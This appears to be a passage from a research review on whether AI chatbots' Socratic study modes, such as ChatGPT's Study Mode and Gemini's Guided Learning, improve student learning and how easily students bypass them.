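Most of these results fit the explanation that AI harms learning when it replaces the practice students need for the test, but can help when students still do that practice or spend the time they save on studying. This would explain why copying equations hurt learning in Turkey while asking for explanations helped at Middlebury. It also fits the results for the Chinese students who kept their normal homework time and the adults who asked only for hints.

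However, much of the support comes from comparing people who chose how to use AI, so some of the pattern may reflect differences in motivation. Contractor and Reyes' data have the same problem. Walker and colleagues report that students who mainly used AI to draft essays lost their advantage when they later wrote without it, but the researchers did not assign anyone to use it that way.

The explanation also doesn't account for several results. In Maryland, grades fell without any sign that students were handing in better homework. At Middlebury, strong students retained the most from using AI, but in China the top third lost the most, 24% compared with 16% for the bottom third. Strong students in China may have had more useful practice to lose, but that is a guess.

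In a trial by Cao and colleagues that Walker and colleagues describe, 199 American college students received AI feedback on practice tasks. Some immediately got the correct answer with an explanation, while others first got encouragement and hints. The students who had to wait for the answer reported more mental effort but scored lower on the later test. The hints may have helped little because all the students were already attempting the tasks, but of the later studies, this one still counts most against the idea that withholding an answer is enough to make students learn more.

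## Do Socratic study modes improve learning, and do students bypass them?

The most direct evidence on the companies' study modes comes from two trials, one by OpenAI and one by Google. Both found some benefit, but they compared a study mode with ordinary studying or teaching, so neither shows that students learn more when a chatbot withholds answers than when it gives them.

### OpenAI's trial of Study Mode

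OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised trial with over 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. A control group studied with ordinary web resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI-generated overviews turned off. Two other groups had access to variants of Study Mode that differed slightly in how they guided students.

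In microeconomics, students with access to Study Mode scored about 15% higher than the control group, which would be a gain of 9 marks if the control group averaged 60 out of 100. The gain was similar for each variant. In neuroscience, the Study Mode students were ahead, but OpenAI could not reliably distinguish their scores from the control group's. Technical and onboarding problems reduced some of these students' study time, which may explain the weaker result. Study Mode may also suit some subjects better than others.

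These are intention-to-treat effects, and some students used Study Mode much less than others during the nominal 40-minute sessions. OpenAI reported the gain as a percentage rather than in standard deviations, so it is hard to compare with other studies. The company was testing its own product, and its analysis was still under way when it published the results in March 2026. OpenAI acknowledged that what matters is whether the gains last, which a short trial with one exam per subject can't show.

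The trial also lacked a third group using ordinary ChatGPT, which would have helped to separate the effect of asking students questions first from the effect of giving them access to explanations. Students at Middlebury College gained from ordinary ChatGPT, so some or all of the microeconomics gain could have come from access to explanations.

OpenAI is running a much larger study in Estonia with the University of Tartu and Stanford University. It involves nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 and tracks persistence, motivation and recall over several months. As of August 2026, its learning outcomes "have not yet been established", according to OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026).

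### Guided Learning in Sierra Leone

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of Gemini's Guided Learning in Sierra Leone, run by Google's LearnLM team and its partner Fab AI. The trial enrolled 1,763 students in 48 maths classes at 12 junior secondary schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. The other classes continued with ordinary lessons. Teachers in both groups received the same training, so the training can't explain a difference between them.

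Students used Guided Learning as part of a teacher-led lesson. The teacher introduced the lesson's objectives and supplied starting questions, then pairs of students shared a device and worked through the material with Gemini. Afterwards, the teacher led a class discussion and summarised the main points.

An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, developed and ran the tests. Students in the Guided Learning classes gained 0.258 SD more than the others, with a 95% range from 0.027 to 0.488. Google describes this as 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. That figure is large for an eight-week trial because the comparison is with typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, which Google puts at only about 0.15 to 0.22 SD a year.

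The result is reasonably good evidence that the lessons helped, though the range almost reaches zero. Some students also missed a test. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics trials, 1,637 students took the final test and 1,423 had results from both tests, which is about 81% of those who enrolled. If different kinds of students dropped out of the two groups, the estimate could be too high or too low.

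Stronger students gained most. The estimated benefit rose by 0.195 standard deviations (SD) for each SD that a student scored above average at the start, which implies a gain of roughly 0.45 SD for a student who began one SD above average and about 0.06 SD for one who began one SD below. The researchers suspect that motivation, reading and familiarity with computers held weaker students back. Gemini's reliance on questions may also have held them back, but the trial didn't test this.

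It is also unclear which part of the lessons helped. The Guided Learning classes had devices, work in pairs, new lesson plans and a chatbot, and the control classes had none of these as part of the trial. *Teaching with Gemini* stresses that the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's. The trial therefore supports well-planned lessons built around a study mode, rather than a student using the same mode alone at home.

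In a smaller UK trial by Google and the tutoring company Eedi, 165 students got help from LearnLM, but human tutors checked every message first, so the trial is weak evidence about an unsupervised study mode.

### Ways around a study mode

Even a study mode that teaches well can't help students who avoid it. Students can bypass the mode and still get the answer by switching it off, asking repeatedly until it tells them, using another tool or never opening it.

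Students have always been able to switch off ChatGPT's Study Mode easily during a conversation, and at launch OpenAI listed this as a feature under the heading "Flexibility". Leah Belsky, OpenAI's vice president of education, said the company was not offering parents or schools tools to lock students into the mode but might explore such controls later, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI launches Study Mode in ChatGPT*.

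It is even easier for students never to open the mode. Common Sense Media's *Parents' Ultimate Guide to ChatGPT Study Mode* points out that regular ChatGPT remains available and students must choose to use Study Mode. They also have to know it exists, and in spring 2026 some users thought it no longer did. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, posted on 12 May that Study Mode seemed to have disappeared, and OpenAI replied that the typed commands "/study" and "/learn" still worked, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Study Mode remains live via shortcuts* (2026). On the forum Hacker News, smokel also reported in *Tell HN* that OpenAI had "silently removed" it.

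These sources are thin, but together they suggest that the mode disappeared from the menu but still worked. By October 2026, OpenAI's help page again described a menu option, but on the web and on Android phones, students had to search for the mode by name or know a shortcut. Claude's Learning mode, now an add-on, is no easier to find by accident.

Students can also turn to a different chatbot. In *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens*, Laura Yeager, an elementary school principal in Oklahoma, told Weldon that "there are many AI programs out there" and that teenagers who want shortcuts will still find them. No ChatGPT setting can prevent students from using other chatbots, and the Turkish trial relied on staff to do so.

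### Do the modes yield under pressure?

Students found ways to get answers from tutoring software long before chatbots. Many older programs gave hints that became more specific with each click, and the last hint often contained the answer. Some students clicked straight through to it, or guessed until the program accepted something. Ryan Baker and colleagues called this "gaming the system" in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), a study of students using a maths tutoring program. Students who often gamed the program scored substantially lower on a later test than those who never did, though this was only a correlation.

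A chatbot has no fixed sequence of hints to click through, but students can keep asking for the answer. Some evidence suggests that study modes resist simple requests. Before Study Mode launched, Common Sense Media asked ChatGPT to turn an answer about *To Kill a Mockingbird* into a paragraph with a few typos, to sound like a ninth grader. Regular ChatGPT complied, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025), while Study Mode declined and offered to work on the paragraph together. This test used only one request, and a student with a deadline might try many.

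The Sierra Leone trial has a much larger sample, with 113,344 messages between students and Gemini. Only 2.1% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution, while 76.4% asked a guiding question. But the researchers classed only 5% of conversations as attempts to get direct answers, so Gemini was rarely pressed for them. The students were also working in pairs in teacher-led lessons, which is probably when they are least likely to push for an answer.

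Students may ask for fewer answers as they get used to a study mode. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that the share of questions seeking a solution fell from 25% in the first week to 10% in the last. These weekly shares are hard to reconcile with the 5% for the whole trial, so the two analyses probably counted different things. The fall resembles the shift among GPT Tutor's students in Turkey. In both trials, an adult was in the room and students had no easy alternative. Students at home might respond to the same frustration by leaving the study mode.

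Socratic modes may work less well in long conversations. Annie, an 11th grader in Alabama, told Weldon that ChatGPT sometimes seemed to forget how she had asked it to teach her as a conversation went on. This is one student's impression, and she was describing her own instructions rather than OpenAI's, but a Socratic mode also has to keep following its instructions for a whole study session.

### How many students leave?

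There seem to be no public figures for how many students leave a study mode or never open one. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that teenagers spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. It also said that users with access to its teen version sent more education-related messages and used tools such as Study Mode. These findings don't show how often students switched to regular ChatGPT when Study Mode asked them a question.

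*Learning Never Stops* gives more detail, though it covers ChatGPT in general. OpenAI identified as many as 70 million conversations a week in which people of all ages seemed to be testing themselves. The learner's own attempt appeared in 58% of these, but OpenAI had selected them because they looked like self-testing. Homework messages peaked at more than 460 million a week in the US alone, and OpenAI acknowledged that its analysis "does not yet establish" how often those students were practising and how often they wanted a quick answer.

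Experience with other educational software suggests that voluntary use could be low. *Teaching with Gemini* cites research that take-up of new tools is often around 5% when people can choose whether to use them. In the Sierra Leone trial, 69% of students in the Guided Learning classes completed the 12 hours the researchers had asked for, but teachers decided when to use it, so the figure is very weak evidence of how many students would choose Guided Learning for their homework.

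An invented calculation shows why uptake matters so much. Suppose 30% of a class stay in a study mode and gain 0.2 SD compared with having no AI. The other 70% switch to an open chatbot and lose 0.19 SD, the estimated exam loss in the Turkish trial. The average effect is:

(0.3 × 0.2) + (0.7 × −0.19) = 0.06 − 0.133 ≈ −0.07 SD

The class loses about 0.07 SD on average, even though the mode helps everyone who uses it. With these numbers, about 49% of students would have to stay in the mode for the class to break even. The assumed gain is optimistic, since GPT Tutor produced no detectable gain over textbooks in Turkey. If the mode neither helped nor harmed learning, the class would lose about 0.13 SD.

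Whether this is a reason to avoid study modes depends on what students would do otherwise. If the whole class would have used an open chatbot anyway, it would have lost 0.19 SD, so the optional mode leaves it about 0.12 SD better off. An optional mode could therefore help students who already use ChatGPT for homework, but a school that introduced chatbots and relied on the same mode could do harm. The benefit for existing users is probably smaller than 0.12 SD, because the students who stay in a study mode are likely to be those who would have copied least.

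### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI has since made bypass somewhat harder for younger users. On 18 August 2026, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version for 13- to 17-year-olds. OpenAI places teenagers in this version automatically if they give their age or if its age-prediction system estimates that they are under 18 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*).

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes several new features, two of which deal directly with answer outsourcing. According to the announcement, homework reminders can recognise when a teenager seems to be trying to shortcut an assignment and redirect them to Study Mode. Teenagers or parents can also choose Study Hours, when Study Mode is on by default.

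The reminders and Study Hours are both weaker than they may sound. According to OpenAI's current help page, *ChatGPT for Teens*, the reminders "may suggest" Study Mode, so the student decides whether to use it. Study Hours are off by default, as is a separate parental setting that starts every new chat in Study Mode. Unless a family changes these settings, a teenager's new chat opens as an ordinary one.

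Study Hours also affect only how a new chat starts. A teenager can get around them by continuing an earlier chat, and Study Hours don't cover Projects or GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT). Teenagers can't change settings that a linked parent manages, but they can unlink the accounts, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. The parent is then notified, which is a deterrent in some families but doesn't stop teenagers from using other chatbots.

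In some workspaces of ChatGPT Edu, the version for educational institutions, an administrator can now require Study Mode for regular conversations, and the button for choosing it then disappears. This requirement doesn't cover GPTs or Projects either, and it applies only to the school's own accounts.

### Should study modes be optional?

There is a good case for letting adults choose whether to use a study mode. A university student may want to check a finished solution, look up a formula or get past a minor step in a larger problem, and a series of questions would waste their time. Answers can also help people learn, as immediate answers with explanations seem to have done in the trial by Cao and colleagues. A mode that students couldn't leave would sometimes withhold what they needed, and might lead them to switch to another chatbot.

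This case is weaker for younger students doing homework. To make an informed choice, students need some idea of how much copying harms their learning, which the students in Turkey who used GPT Base seemed to lack. Schoolchildren also don't choose their assignments, so many will want to finish quickly. A default helps because students who don't care which mode they use will probably stay in the one they start in, but it does less for students determined to get the answer.

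A school can enforce a study mode during lessons, when teachers can see what students are using. The Sierra Leone trial is the best evidence for doing so, but weaker students gained less from it, which is a reason to pair the mode with help from a teacher. Homework is much harder to control, because students can use their own accounts and devices.

Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) reports that the two largest school districts in the US announced bans on student use of generative AI in September 2026. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

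For the youngest children, a ban gives up little that researchers have shown to work, since the main trials tested students in grade 7 or above. The trade-off is worse for older students because a ban rules out supervised lessons like those for grades 7 and 8 in Sierra Leone, yet is hardest to enforce at home, where students are most likely to copy worksheet answers from a chatbot.
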